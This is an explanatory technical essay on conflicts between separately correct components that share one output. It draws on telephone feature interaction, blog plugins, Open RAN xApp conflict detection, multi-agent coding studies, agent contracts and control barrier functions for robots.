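# Conflicts between AI filters and agents that share one output

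## How correct components produce contradictory outputs

In many AI systems, several classifiers, filters or tool-using agents act on the same thing, such as a reply to a user, a brake or a file. Each can work correctly while the combined result is contradictory, garbled or unsafe. Engineers encountered this problem decades ago in the telephone network, which still provides the standard example.

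Call waiting lets a subscriber take a second call during a first. *Making a Simple Interface Complex* (Griffeth, 1996) gives an example in which Nancy is talking to Greg when John rings. John hears ringing instead of the busy tone, and Nancy hears a special tone. By briefly pressing the switch-hook, she puts Greg on hold and speaks to John. Call forwarding on busy sends an incoming call to another number whenever the line is in use. Each feature works on its own, but if Nancy has both, the exchange can either signal her or forward John's call, and whichever it does, the other feature fails. *Feature Interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002) points out that the subscriber doesn't get what she expected in either case, even though neither feature has a bug to repair.

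Computer-controlled telephone switches made such features possible in the 1960s, according to Zave's *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (1999). Different developers usually built the features at different times and tested each one by itself. Griffeth's employer, the telephone research company Bellcore, kept a long list of written requirements for how features should behave together. Griffeth took eight common features, which make 28 pairs, and found 37 specified interactions across 20 of the pairs. Researchers have held workshops on the subject since 1992.

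The parts of the telephone case recur in AI systems. The *shared output* is the one place where several components' decisions take effect. For Nancy it is the handling of the second call; elsewhere it may be a reply, a tool call (a language model's request that another program do something), an actuator or a file. A *component* is any classifier, filter, controller or agent that can influence the shared output. A *filter* inspects a proposed output and permits, refuses or rewrites it, while an *agent* chooses actions toward a goal and is often a language model that calls tools. A component's *proposal* is the shared output that would result if that component alone decided it. The *arbiter* is the rule or program that turns several proposals into one output. If nobody has designed an arbiter, the last component to write usually determines the output.

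*Feature interaction* is the software-engineering term for behaviour that appears only when separately correct components run together. It needn't be bad. Zave describes a phone system with several "busy treatments", each of which has an action (such as forwarding the call or offering voice mail), a condition for taking it, and a priority. The system applies only the highest-priority treatment whose condition holds. If treatments B1 and B2 both qualify and B2 ranks higher, B1 does nothing, although its own specification requires it to act. This interaction is deliberate. The priority rule serves as an arbiter, which lets developers add new treatments without changing old ones. Without it, whoever added B2 would have had to rewrite B1's condition from "E1" to "E1 and not E2", where E2 is B2's condition.

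### The weather plugin and the smiley plugin

*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) applies the telephone engineers' idea to machine learning. Its neatest example doesn't involve machine learning and comes from WordPress, a program for running blogs, which accepts plugins that alter a post before readers see it. One plugin replaces "[:weather:]" with a weather display. Another replaces ":]" with a smiley. The weather tag ends in the same two characters that the smiley plugin looks for.

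If the weather plugin runs first, it replaces the whole tag, the smiley plugin finds nothing to change, and the reader sees the weather. If the smiley plugin runs first, it turns the final ":]" into a face. The weather plugin can't find its tag and does nothing, so the reader sees "[:weather" followed by a smiley. Each plugin did what its author promised, given the text it received. A result has *order dependence* if it changes with the order in which components run or their proposals arrive. Filters that repair a chatbot's reply one after another can have this problem too.

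Once someone has seen the problem, it is easy to fix by running the smiley plugin last. But Kästner and colleagues argue that it isn't obvious how a better specification of either plugin could have prevented it. If each plugin's specification required the original post as input, nobody could use two plugins on one post. If it allowed for any change another plugin might already have made, it could guarantee nothing definite about the user's text. Somebody has to check particular combinations, and their number grows quickly, with ten plugins making 45 pairs and 1,013 possible groups of two or more.

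### Why testing each part is not enough

The essay's argument starts from the specifications that let engineers safely divide a large system into parts. A part's specification determines whether its output is correct for any given input. Kästner and colleagues illustrate this with a tax program in three parts, one for adjusted gross income, one for deductions and one that writes out the return. If the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the fault lies in the income part, and anyone can check that. If every part gives the correct output for the input it receives, the return is correct. Repairing one part never makes the return less correct.

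Learned components don't come with specifications of this kind, because people train a model when they can't write the rule down. Two people may disagree about whether a caption is good, and even where everybody agrees on the right answer, nobody expects the model to find it every time. According to the essay, 30% correct answers would be satisfying on some hard problems, while 99% is merely okay on others. A single wrong answer therefore doesn't count as a bug the way a single wrong tax return does. Instead of a specification, the developer has each component's score on a test set.

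Component scores can't be combined the way specifications can. If two filters are each right on 95% of inputs, the share on which both are right could be anywhere from 90% to 95%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap, and separate test reports don't show the overlap. These figures also don't cover Nancy's case, in which both components are right and their proposals still conflict. Even improving one component may not improve the system. In an image-captioning system that the essay discusses, correcting the output of the first of three models made the final caption worse. Testing each component alone therefore can't establish that the whole system works, so somebody has to test the whole system.

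Kästner and colleagues then soften their contrast between ordinary and learned software to a difference of degree. Ordinary software almost never has a textbook specification either. Most specifications are informal prose that covers part of the behaviour and leaves out side effects or resource use, and plenty of software has no written specification. They still hold that, for ordinary software, engineers could *in principle* supply the missing part when needed and use it to decide where the fault lies. Some behaviour is hard to specify even then. In a house where separate controllers run the heater, the ceiling fan and the windows, warm air drifts past the fan and out of the window. A complete account of the heater's effect on the room would have to include the floor plan, the airflow and the other two controllers.

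That qualification seems right, since the telephone features and the plugins had reasonably clear specifications and collided anyway. Missing specifications remove the usual means of foreseeing a collision and tracing it afterwards, but they don't cause it. According to the essay, though, imperfect division into parts mostly works, and most WordPress plugins work together.

It reports no experiment and predates today's language-model agents, but later work supplies some of the evidence. Open RAN is a design for mobile networks in which small control programs called xApps, often from different vendors, adjust the radio equipment. Its rules require developers to train and validate a learned xApp offline before release. Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh (2025), in *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler*, showed in simulation that trained xApps can still conflict. They also showed that two xApps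 may conflict under some network conditions and coexist under others, so a pair that passes one joint test may fail another.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration that language models can each write correct code that fails when combined. Its benchmark includes 85 pairs of programming tasks that change the same code in incompatible ways. In every pair, correct solutions to the two tasks pass their own tests but fail the combined tests when merged mechanically, even though another version of the code passes them all. A single agent running Claude Opus 4.8 solved 62% of the pairs when it received both tasks. Two such agents, each with one task and no knowledge of the other, produced working joint code for only 16%, although each agent generally passed its own tests. Strong coding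 ability in each agent therefore helped only a little when the tasks conflicted. The researchers kept only conflicting pairs, so the 16% doesn't measure how often conflicts occur in ordinary work.

Plain-language instructions evidently don't eliminate the problem, even though they are closer to a specification than anything a 2021 classifier had. In *SkillFusion*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a type of task. They joined the text of five independently written spreadsheet skills end to end, and the agent then did worse on a spreadsheet benchmark than it did with no skill at all. Some of that loss may come from the length of the combined instructions, since models also follow long lists of compatible requirements less well.

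### Forms of failure

Collisions between correct components take several forms, which call for different remedies.

- Opposite commands: two components set the same variable to different values, which is a *direct conflict*. In *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026), an energy-saving xApp lowers a cell's transmit power while a second xApp raises it to improve coverage.
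- Permit against refuse: one component allows what another forbids. Calder and colleagues imagine a caller, A, who has barred all calls from her own phone to C. She rings B, whose busy line forwards to C. Putting the call through defeats the bar, and stopping it defeats the forwarding.
- Overlapping edits: two components rewrite the same passage. One developer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, another wants an option for descending order, and in an illustration by Mediratta and colleagues each developer's agent replaces the same sorting command with its own version.
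- Order dependence: the weather and smiley plugins.
- Components that keep undoing each other: Zave describes a "Call ASAP" feature that connects two people as soon as both their phones are idle. Alice and Bob each activate it to reach the other. Both copies start dialling at about the same moment, each finds a line engaged by the other's attempt, both wait a short while and try again, and so on, with both phones idle in between.
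- *Indirect conflict*: two components set different variables that affect the same result. Cinemre and colleagues give the case of one xApp that changes a cell's offset (a setting that shifts phones between neighbouring cells) to balance the load, while another tilts the antenna to gain capacity. Both are moving the edge of the cell.
- Action on a *stale read*: an agent relies on a value that another agent has since changed, as in Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, where one agent copied a faulty setting on a live server cluster shortly before a second agent corrected the original, and both reported success.

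The categories overlap. The blog plugins involve both overlapping edits and order dependence, and a stale read can cause almost any of the other problems.

A separate question for all of them is whether any output would have satisfied every component. In a *disagreement*, the proposals differ but some available output would satisfy every component. For the plugins, that output is the post that results from running the weather plugin first. For the two sorting requests, it is a single command that ignores capitals and can reverse the order. (Mediratta and colleagues call their task pairs "contradictory", but every pair has a joint solution by construction, so these are disagreements.) In an *irreconcilable conflict*, no available output would satisfy every component. A's call to C is one, because the exchange either connects the call or doesn't. A smarter way of combining the two features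 can't change that, so somebody has to decide which feature gives way.

Whether correct components contradict each other depends largely on how precisely their requirements are stated. Huang and colleagues describe two spreadsheet skills, one recommending a particular software library for editing workbooks and the other prescribing only the programming language's standard library for auditing them. The two instructions barely conflict as written, but they would contradict each other without the words "for editing" and "for auditing".

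### Telling a conflict from a mistake

In all of these cases, each component did its own task correctly. Conflicts also arise when a component makes a mistake, and the two kinds can look the same from outside. Suppose the log shows that one filter permitted a reply and a second refused it. If both enforce the same rule, one of them may have misread the text, and the remedy is a better filter. But if the first checks for medical accuracy and the second for personal data, both are right about a reply that accurately describes a named patient's illness. Retraining won't make these two filters agree, nor should it.

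The tax program suggests a way to tell the cases apart, which is to judge each component by its own specification, on the input it actually received. Someone who compared the weather plugin's output with the original post would wrongly blame the weather plugin, when the smiley plugin had already broken the tag it received. The checks that Mediratta and colleagues ran on their task pairs can be used for agents too: each side passes alone, the two together fail, and a joint solution exists. If the first check fails, there is a plain defect to fix before looking for an interaction. If only the last one fails, the conflict may be irreconcilable.

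Sometimes the method can't identify which component is at fault because nobody wrote the relevant specification. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a coding job in which one sub-agent wrote a function for file permissions and another wrote the tests. The function returned an integer, but the tests expected strings such as "755". Either format would have been fine if both sub-agents had used it, so the error can't be assigned to one of them. Whatever divided up the work should have specified the format.

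*Even Good Bots Fight* (2016) is a well-known example of the opposite error, seeing conflict where there is none. It examined ten years of edits to 13 language editions of Wikipedia, counted how often one automated editor, or bot, reversed another's change, and concluded that even benevolent bots end up in conflict. In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) examined what the bots had been doing and found that the great majority of these reversals were routine and often collaborative work. In their most striking case, from March 2013, a bot called Addbot undid 146,614 contributions by other bots in about twenty days. It was removing links between language editions that a new central database had made redundant, and Wikipedia's bot reviewers had approved the work in advance. This happened after the period covered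 by the 2016 paper, but that paper's method would have counted it as conflict.

Real conflicts between bots do occur. If one bot were programmed to delete images that lack a properly formatted copyright justification and another to restore them, they could reverse each other indefinitely. But Geiger and Halfaker warn that different kinds of dispute all appear as reversals in the edit records, and that the records alone may not be enough to tell them apart. A monitor that counts how often one agent overwrites another will have the same limitation. Repeated back-and-forth over the same item is better evidence of a conflict than a single reversal, but someone still has to find out what each component was supposed to do.

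## Finding which components can conflict

A search for conflicts starts with an inventory of what each component can touch. Five steps produce one.

1. List every shared output, including individual settings.
2. For each shared output, write down which components can propose a value, which can refuse it, which can rewrite it, and which can act on it directly without passing any check.
3. For each component, record what it reads, how often it acts and which results it affects, including results it was never supposed to affect.
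4. Draw arrows from each component to the variables it sets, from each variable to the results it affects, and from each result to the components that read it.
5. Look for places where arrows from different components meet, and for chains that lead from one component to another.

Suppose a shop runs a customer-service assistant. A language model proposes each reply, a safety filter can refuse it, and a privacy filter can rewrite it. The model can also issue refunds on a customer's account, and a fraud detector can freeze that account. The second step shows that the model and the fraud detector can both change the account. The third step may show that the fraud detector uses the number of recent refunds. Each refund the model grants would then make a freeze more likely, even though neither component's description mentions the other.

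Design documents usually provide enough information for the first two steps, but they seldom list every result that a component affects. Mobile network researchers have spent several years trying to identify these results.

### Three classes of conflict in mobile networks

The xApps that adjust an Open RAN network, many of them machine-learned, repeat their control cycle every 10 milliseconds to 1 second. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN*, count more than 2,000 adjustable parameters per cell, the area that one set of radio equipment covers. Their three lookup tables show which xApps use each parameter, which performance measures each parameter affects, and which xApps are responsible for each measure. A timestamped log of recent changes lets the operator work out how often each xApp acts.

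The O-RAN Alliance, the industry body that writes the specifications, recognises direct conflicts (over a shared parameter), indirect conflicts (over a shared result) and implicit conflicts. Adamczyk and Kliks (2023), in *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC*, describe a direct conflict in which one xApp assigns a phone to a cell just before another assigns it to a different cell. Only the second assignment lasts, so the first xApp may assess the effect of its decision incorrectly.

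*PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an indirect conflict. One program saves energy by reducing bandwidth and transmit power, while another takes a large share of the radio capacity for video. Both change users' throughput, the amount of data that reaches them per second.

In an implicit conflict, the connection between components is hard to see. *Learning and Reconstructing Conflicts in O-RAN* (Zolghadr, Santos and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which one xApp divides capacity among groups of users, which changes their throughput. A second xApp uses throughput to decide on handovers, which move a phone from one cell to another. The first xApp can therefore trigger unintended handovers.

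Researchers disagree about how to separate indirect conflicts from implicit ones. Wadud and colleagues find the official definitions unclear and supply their own. Brach del Prever and colleagues hold that the two classes differ only in whether anyone can observe the dependency, so their method treats them together. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) classes a conflict as implicit when a measured effect is missing from the table of known effects, so adding the entry makes the conflict indirect. Zolghadr and colleagues instead classify conflicts by the structure of the dependency, looking for a chain from one xApp through a performance measure to a second xApp that reads it. Because the definitions differ so much, it makes little sense to compare counts of implicit conflicts across studies.

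### Why shared parameters are the easy part

An operator can find shared parameters before installing any applications. According to Brach del Prever and colleagues, each application's developer supplies a manifest, a file that lists the parameters the application controls and the measures it needs. Each xApp also registers with the network's controller for the parameters it wants to change. If the lists are complete, comparing them reveals every possible direct conflict.

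The lists don't show how the parameters affect the network, which often depends on the situation. An energy saver and an xApp that maximises throughput may make similar choices when few people are using the network and opposite ones when many are. Effects can also appear later and in another part of the network. Wadud and colleagues mention a small change in transmit power that might cause failed handovers seconds later. Somebody therefore has to measure the effects in a test network or the live one. Access permissions for software agents have the same gap. They show which agents may write to a database, but not which reports, alerts and other agents depend on the figures in it.

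### A small graph, worked through

Consider a simplified, invented network with three controllers, three parameters and two performance measures.

| Controller | Reads | Sets |
|---|---|---|
| Energy saver | the clock | transmit power |
| Coverage controller | dropped calls | transmit power, antenna tilt |
| Load balancer | throughput | cell offset |

Tests have established that transmit power affects throughput, and that antenna tilt and cell offset both affect dropped calls.

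Transmit power has arrows from both the energy saver and the coverage controller, so these two controllers could conflict directly. Dropped calls depend on tilt, which the coverage controller sets, and on offset, which the load balancer sets, so these two controllers could conflict indirectly. If a single controller set both tilt and offset, there would be no conflict between controllers, because it would only be balancing its own choices.

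You can find implicit conflicts, in Zolghadr and colleagues' sense, by following the arrows from one controller to a measure that another reads. The energy saver sets power, power changes throughput, and the load balancer reads throughput and moves the offset in response. These two controllers share no parameter and, as far as the tests show, affect no common result, so neither of the earlier checks would have paired them. The coverage controller also reaches the load balancer through power and throughput, and the load balancer reaches the coverage controller through dropped calls. This forms a loop in which the two can keep reacting to each other indefinitely.

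Suppose transmit power also affects dropped calls, but the tests missed this, so the first drawing has no arrow between them. The energy saver would then conflict indirectly with the load balancer and the coverage controller, because power would affect dropped calls along with the load balancer's offset and the coverage controller's tilt. Changes in power could also trigger the coverage controller, which monitors dropped calls. The first drawing shows none of these three interactions.

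Even a complete drawing shows only where conflicts are possible. Whether they occur depends on the values the controllers choose, and the detection methods below differ mainly in when they check those values.

### Catching conflicts in a running network

Adamczyk and Kliks route every command from an xApp through a checkpoint before it reaches the base stations. The checkpoint logs the sender, the phone or cell concerned, the parameters and how long the command should last. It reports a direct conflict if a new command shares both a target and a parameter with one still in force. To find indirect conflicts, it checks whether two commands change parameters in the same group. Each group contains parameters that affect the same thing, such as the edge of a cell, and the operator can define the groups by hand, take them from a standard or have the system learn them. The checkpoint can catch both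 kinds of conflict before the new command takes effect, but it misses an indirect conflict if the two parameters aren't already in one group.

The framework detects implicit conflicts only after performance has dropped. It then increments a counter for recent changes that correlate with the drop. When a counter passes a threshold, the framework reports the xApps responsible.

Adamczyk and Kliks simulated 19 base stations and 380 moving users to test the direct and indirect checks, but not the implicit one. One xApp tuned handovers to prevent lost connections and pointless switching back and forth, and the other shifted phones away from busy cells. When the two conflicted, a fixed priority decided between them, which left a trade-off between their goals. Preferring the handover xApp reduced handovers by over 7% but blocked more calls. Preferring the load balancer cut blocked calls by over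 7% but increased lost connections and handovers.

*Detection and mitigation of indirect conflicts between xApps* (Adamczyk and Kliks, 2023) reports a smaller simulation, with weaker results than the abstract suggests. The simulation ran a similar pair of xApps for 200 simulated seconds under each setting. When the handover xApp had priority, mean user satisfaction rose from 63.27% to 65.50%, and handovers that bounced a phone back and forth fell from 3,371 to 3,273. The abstract also reports significantly fewer lost connections, but the results table lists 204 both with and without that priority.

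Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, moved the framework from simulation to real radio transmission, with one base station and three phones. Two xApps divided the capacity between two *slices*, portions of the network set aside for particular users. One favoured slice A according to its share of the phones, and the other always split the capacity equally. With one phone in each slice, both xApps gave each slice 50%. When a third phone joined slice A, the first xApp gave that slice the average of two-thirds and one-half, about 58%, while the second still gave it 50%. The xApps, which each ran every ten seconds, then began overwriting each other's settings.

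The standard deviation of the phones' download speeds averaged 2.964 megabits per second in ten runs without the framework and 0.649 in ten runs with it, a 78% reduction. The checkpoint therefore works on real equipment, at least for a direct conflict. It resolved each clash by rejecting the equal-split xApp's command, so uninstalling that xApp would probably have steadied the speeds just as well.

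### Profiling each program on its own

Brach del Prever and colleagues built PACIFISTA, a system that looks for conflicts before installation. It runs each program in a test network, or sandbox, and records which settings the program chooses and how the network performs. It makes a separate profile for each set of conditions, such as the number of users, their movements and their traffic. Then it draws a graph like the one above and compares the profiles of any two programs whose arrows meet.

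The comparison uses cumulative curves. For capacity, which the network hands out in blocks, the curve F(x) is the share of the time in which an xApp assigned x blocks or fewer. One measure of distance is the largest vertical gap between two curves, max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|, which lies between 0 and 1. It detects differences well but hardly reflects their size. If one xApp always assigns 10 blocks, the gap is 1 whether the other always assigns 11 or 40. PACIFISTA therefore judges severity by a second distance, based on the area between the curves. In the experiments, two pairs of xApps had almost the same gap, 0.98 and 1.00, but area-based distances of 0.49 and 0.81.

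The experiments ran on Colosseum, an emulator that connects real software-controlled radios by cable and imitates open-air conditions. The network had six users, one base station and 50 blocks. Five of the eight xApps drew their allocations at random around preset averages, and three had learned theirs by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. When an energy saver and a throughput maximiser ran together, the allocation swung back and forth. Throughput was about half that of the maximiser alone, and the network used more blocks than with the energy saver alone, so neither xApp achieved its goal.

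A large difference in a shared parameter can also be harmless. Two xApps gave very different amounts of capacity to the slice for urgent traffic, with an area-based distance of 0.65, but the distance between the resulting queues of unsent data was only 0.01, because the slice carried so little traffic that either allocation was enough. PACIFISTA therefore lets the operator set a tolerance for differences in performance. At a tolerance of 0.25, one of the random xApps could run alongside only one of the other four, and at 0.5 it could run alongside any one of three. The scores are for choosing which programs to install. As *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* points out, PACIFISTA doesn't arbitrate between individual commands once the programs are running.

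The profiles come from programs running alone, and their joint behaviour depends on how often each one acts. If two xApps set the same parameter every second, it may oscillate. If one acts every 0.1 seconds and the other every 5, the faster one mostly gets its way. Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, use this to predict the joint result without running the two together. They average the separate curves and give xApp i the weight

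wᵢ = (1/τᵢ) / Σⱼ(1/τⱼ),

where τᵢ is the time between its commands. Suppose the energy saver acts every 2 seconds and the maximiser every 10. Their weights are 5/6 and 1/6. If the energy saver alone assigns ten blocks or fewer 90% of the time, and the maximiser alone does so 6% of the time, the prediction for the two together is 5/6 × 90% + 1/6 × 6% = 76%.

On Colosseum, with two xApps, three users and three combinations of timing, the largest gap between the predicted and measured throughput curves ranged from 0.08 to 0.17. Predictions of the assigned blocks were worse, with gaps from 0.21 to 0.45. The worst case was when the energy saver acted five times as often as the maximiser. The energy saver changes its allocation in small steps and always leaves enough capacity for current requests, so it seldom reached its usual low settings when the maximiser interfered. The method assumes that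 each xApp keeps behaving as it did alone, and the loop in the small graph above would break that assumption. Timing within the cycle also matters, because if two xApps both act every second but one always acts just after the other, the later one controls the parameter nearly all the time.

### Learning the missing arrows from data

Zolghadr and colleagues object that PACIFISTA's graph depends on an arbitrary set of tests and on how closely the sandbox resembles the real network. If no test triggers an effect, such as that of transmit power on dropped calls in the example, the graph has no arrow for it. They instead infer the arrows from recorded parameter values and performance measures, using a graph neural network, a model that combines information from linked items. Here each item is a moment in time, linked to the moments just before and after it, and the model is trained to reproduce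 the values recorded at each moment. The method then calculates how strongly the parameters and measures correlate in the model's output and draws an arrow wherever the correlation passes a threshold. The xApps' registrations supply the remaining arrows.

With a threshold of 0.5, at least 450 samples and 600 rounds of training, the method recovered the whole graph. But the data came from a few equations linking four xApps, seven parameters and four measures, not from a real or simulated radio network. The researchers also chose the threshold by trial, scoring it against the correct graph, which an operator wouldn't have. Two values can also be correlated without either affecting the other, so Zolghadr and colleagues plan to look for causal relationships instead. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* cites later work that uses causal inference to estimate how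 much a parameter changes a measure.

To handle larger numbers of xApps, Wadud and colleagues trained neural networks to classify conflicts in synthetic data with 5 to 50 xApps. They also tested the classifiers in a simulated network laid out like Dublin's. They report near-perfect accuracy, and classification 3.2 times as fast as with hand-written rules. They generated the data because most xApps aren't open source and a network that runs several of them may never produce the rarer conflicts. Those are fair reasons, but generated data contain only the dependencies that somebody thought to include, so high accuracy on them doesn't measure how many hidden conflicts the classifier would miss in a real network.

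### What a real radio adds

In *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026) recorded conflicts over the air with five phones and three slices. One xApp capped each slice at roughly a third of the cell's capacity and adjusted the caps as traffic changed. Another guaranteed 40% of the cell's capacity to one phone in each slice. Each guarantee exceeded its slice's cap, and the three guarantees totaled 120% of the cell's capacity. In 17 minutes, the detector logged 147 direct, 49 indirect and 11 implicit conflicts.

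These counts mostly reflect the set-up. The researchers arranged the clash on purpose, and the detector ignored repeats within 20 seconds. Each logged round of guarantees broke three caps and one overall budget, which is why 147 is three times 49. The "direct" conflicts were between a slice's cap and a phone's guarantee. These are different parameters, so the usual definition would class the conflicts as indirect. The "implicit" conflicts were repeated changes to a slice's share. The researchers say fluctuating traffic could have caused these changes without any interaction between xApps. The researchers didn't measure whether users noticed anything.

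A drawing based on the design documents would not have shown some of the equipment's behavior. The base station did not enforce the caps strictly, and slices exceeded them in 13% of the readings in one period and 39% in another. It also rejected 11 of the 207 guarantees because the xApp was still using an identifier that had changed when the phone reconnected. These rejections are a reason to record in an inventory how each component identifies what it acts on, as well as what it reads and sets.

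Inventories also go out of date. Adamczyk (2023), in *Challenges for conflict mitigation in O-RAN's RAN Intelligent Controllers*, warns that operators must revise their conflict settings as applications are added or removed, and that doing this by hand is slow and error-prone. The controllers' internal logic is also often opaque, which makes conflicts hard to trace to their causes. Adamczyk recommends testing each new application in a laboratory or a detailed network simulation. If the test finds a conflict, the operator can leave the application out, remove whatever it conflicts with, or install it and accept the drawbacks. Adamczyk also calls for standard measures of conflict detection, including the rates of missed conflicts and false alarms. The over-the-air experiments of 2025 and 2026 did not report either rate.

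## Specifying what counts as a conflict

To count missed conflicts and false alarms, we need a definition of when a conflict exists at a given moment. We can define this using *accepted sets*. For each component i and situation x, let Sᵢ(x) be the set of outputs that i accepts in x. An output is acceptable to every component if it is in the intersection of these sets.

Suppose one filter accepts replies of at most 100 words and another accepts only replies that include a 60-word legal notice. The model writes a 90-word answer. The length filter would leave it unchanged, while the notice filter would extend it to 150 words. This is only a disagreement, because a 40-word answer followed by the notice would satisfy both filters. If the notice were 120 words long, no reply could satisfy both, and the conflict would be irreconcilable.

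When some outputs meet every requirement, a program can settle a disagreement by searching for one of them, without any requirement giving way. Applying a priority rule before that search would drop a required notice unnecessarily. In an irreconcilable conflict, no output meets every requirement, so a system that keeps asking the model to try again will never finish unless a requirement gives way or the designer finds a new kind of output, such as a link to the notice.

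Checking the components in pairs can miss a conflict among three or more of them. If one filter accepts only outputs A and B, another only B and C, and a third only A and C, every pair has an output in common but no output passes all three.

Whether two accepted sets overlap can also depend on the situation x. *Sort-Stratified Semantics for Temporal Conflict Detection in ODRL Policies* (2026) examines policies on how people may use data or other content. Two policies are in static conflict if no possible use satisfies both, which can be checked before any use takes place. The paper also defines a run-time conflict, in which an actual use breaks at least one of the policies, for example by exceeding a cap. If some other use would have satisfied both policies, their accepted sets overlap, and the run-time conflict is only a violation.

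Detectors often use a looser definition of conflict than the theory behind them. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (Chu, Shedden and colleagues, 2023) defines a conflict between two drone controllers as a moment from which no possible future satisfies both requirements. Its detector, however, reports a conflict whenever two controllers act on an overlapping part of the environment, such as the drone's direction of flight. The detector therefore also reports cases where both requirements could still be satisfied, so its alert count would overstate how often the drone faces an irreconcilable conflict.

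### What a component's contract should contain

Someone has to write down the accepted sets, and one way to do this is *design by contract*, a software engineering method that records what must be true before a part of a program runs and what that part then guarantees. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) adapts the method to language-model agents. Each contract specifies a class of acceptable outcomes rather than one correct answer, and the class can include declining to act or passing the case to a person.

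The table gives invented contracts for two components of the shop assistant from the previous section.

| Entry | Refund agent | Fraud detector |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Refunds to the customer in the conversation | Freezing customers' accounts |
| Preconditions | The customer has logged in and the order exists | The payment history is at most 15 minutes old |
| Accepted outputs | If a refund is due: pay it now, or pass the request to an employee | If the fraud score is above the limit: anything that leaves the account frozen |
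| How long a proposal stays valid | One minute, or until the account changes | Until the next payment or refund |
| On timeout | Pay nothing and pass the request to an employee | Leave the account as it is and alert an employee |
| Can the shop undo it? | Often not | Yes, though the customer may have missed a purchase |

Suppose a refund is due, the fraud score is above the limit, and the shop can't pay into a frozen account. If the refund agent's contract allowed only immediate payment, the conflict would be irreconcilable. But the contract also allows a handover, so freezing the account and passing the refund to an employee satisfies both components.

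If every contract accepts "do nothing and ask a person", no intersection is ever empty, so the definition never detects a conflict. Song suggests tracking how often an agent abstains when it could have acted, alongside how often it does something prohibited. Doing nothing can also cause harm. In *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement*, Wu and Lyu (2026) cite news reports of robotaxis that blocked ambulances in San Francisco and Austin as examples of what can happen when a car stops because it finds no manoeuvre that satisfies all its rules.

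The time limit on proposals protects against stale reads. The timeout entry prevents the related error of treating a failed lookup as an answer. Song gives the example of an agent that assumes a facility has zero capacity because its database timed out. The contract template therefore distinguishes between lookups that returned a value, found nothing, failed, or returned an outdated value. If required evidence is missing or outdated, the agent must abstain or refer the case to a person, and name the missing item.

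Song's template has no separate entry for whether an action can be undone, but that information helps when time is short. The shop can reopen an account it froze by mistake but may never recover a mistaken refund, so freezing the account first is usually safer.

A component's contract covers only that component's work, so it can't settle which component yields when two conflict. Song starts with a contract for the whole system and adds contracts for handovers between agents. Rules for irreconcilable conflicts belong in the system contract, where every component's owner can see them. Each rule has a permanent identifier, so a log entry can show which rule was overridden. Song illustrates the method with two case studies but reports no controlled experiment, so there is no measurement of how many conflicts such contracts prevent.

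### Barrier functions and a robot between two objects

For machines that move, a short formula can define the accepted set. Engineers choose a safety margin h, such as the distance to an obstacle, that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the limit. The margin is a *control barrier function* if, in every state, at least one available command satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the margin's rate of change and α is a positive constant. With α = 1 per second, a margin of 0.3 m may shrink by at most 0.3 m/s, a margin of 0.1 m by at most 0.1 m/s, and a margin of zero not at all. If the inequality always holds, a margin that starts at h(0) is still at least h(0)e^(−αt) after t seconds, so it can't fall below zero. A larger α lets the machine approach faster and brake later.

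*Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) defines the set of commands that satisfy this inequality in a given state, which is the filter's Sᵢ(x). The filter replaces a planner's proposed command with the nearest one in this set, so a proposal that already satisfies the inequality passes unchanged. In the notation of *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), the filter minimises ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to the inequality, where u_nom is the planner's proposal. This works only while the set contains at least one command, and a second filter can rule out every command that the first accepts.

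For example, suppose a robot in a narrow corridor can move at any velocity u between −1 and 1 m/s, where positive is forward. One object approaches from the front at 0.8 m/s and another from behind at 0.5 m/s. Both are 0.3 m away, and α is 1 per second for both filters.

- The front gap changes at −0.8 − u. The front filter requires −0.8 − u ≥ −0.3, so u ≤ −0.5.
- The rear gap changes at u − 0.5. The rear filter requires u − 0.5 ≥ −0.3, so u ≥ 0.2.

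Each filter alone leaves the robot a wide choice of speeds, but no speed satisfies both. If both requirements are relaxed by the same amount t, the robot needs a speed of at least 0.2 − t and at most −0.5 + t. The smallest t that allows such a speed is 0.35 m/s, which gives u = −0.15 m/s. Both gaps then shrink at 0.65 m/s instead of the permitted 0.3 m/s.

No speed works because the two gaps together shrink at 1.3 m/s, while the filters together allow only 0.6 m/s. The robot can't change this rate by moving along the corridor, since any movement that widens one gap narrows the other by the same amount. The gaps total 0.6 m, so a collision will follow within 0.46 seconds unless an object slows down or the robot can leave the corridor.

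Changing α doesn't help for long. With α = 5, both filters would accept −0.15 m/s at first, but they would conflict again about a quarter of a second later, when the combined gap had shrunk to 0.26 m. With α = 1, no speed satisfies both filters at these approach speeds once the combined gap falls below 1.3 m, which a check in advance could have revealed.

### Checking compatibility in advance

Barrier functions are *compatible* in a state if a single available command satisfies all their inequalities. *SafeSpace* (2026) uses the term "conjunctively compatible" for the same condition.

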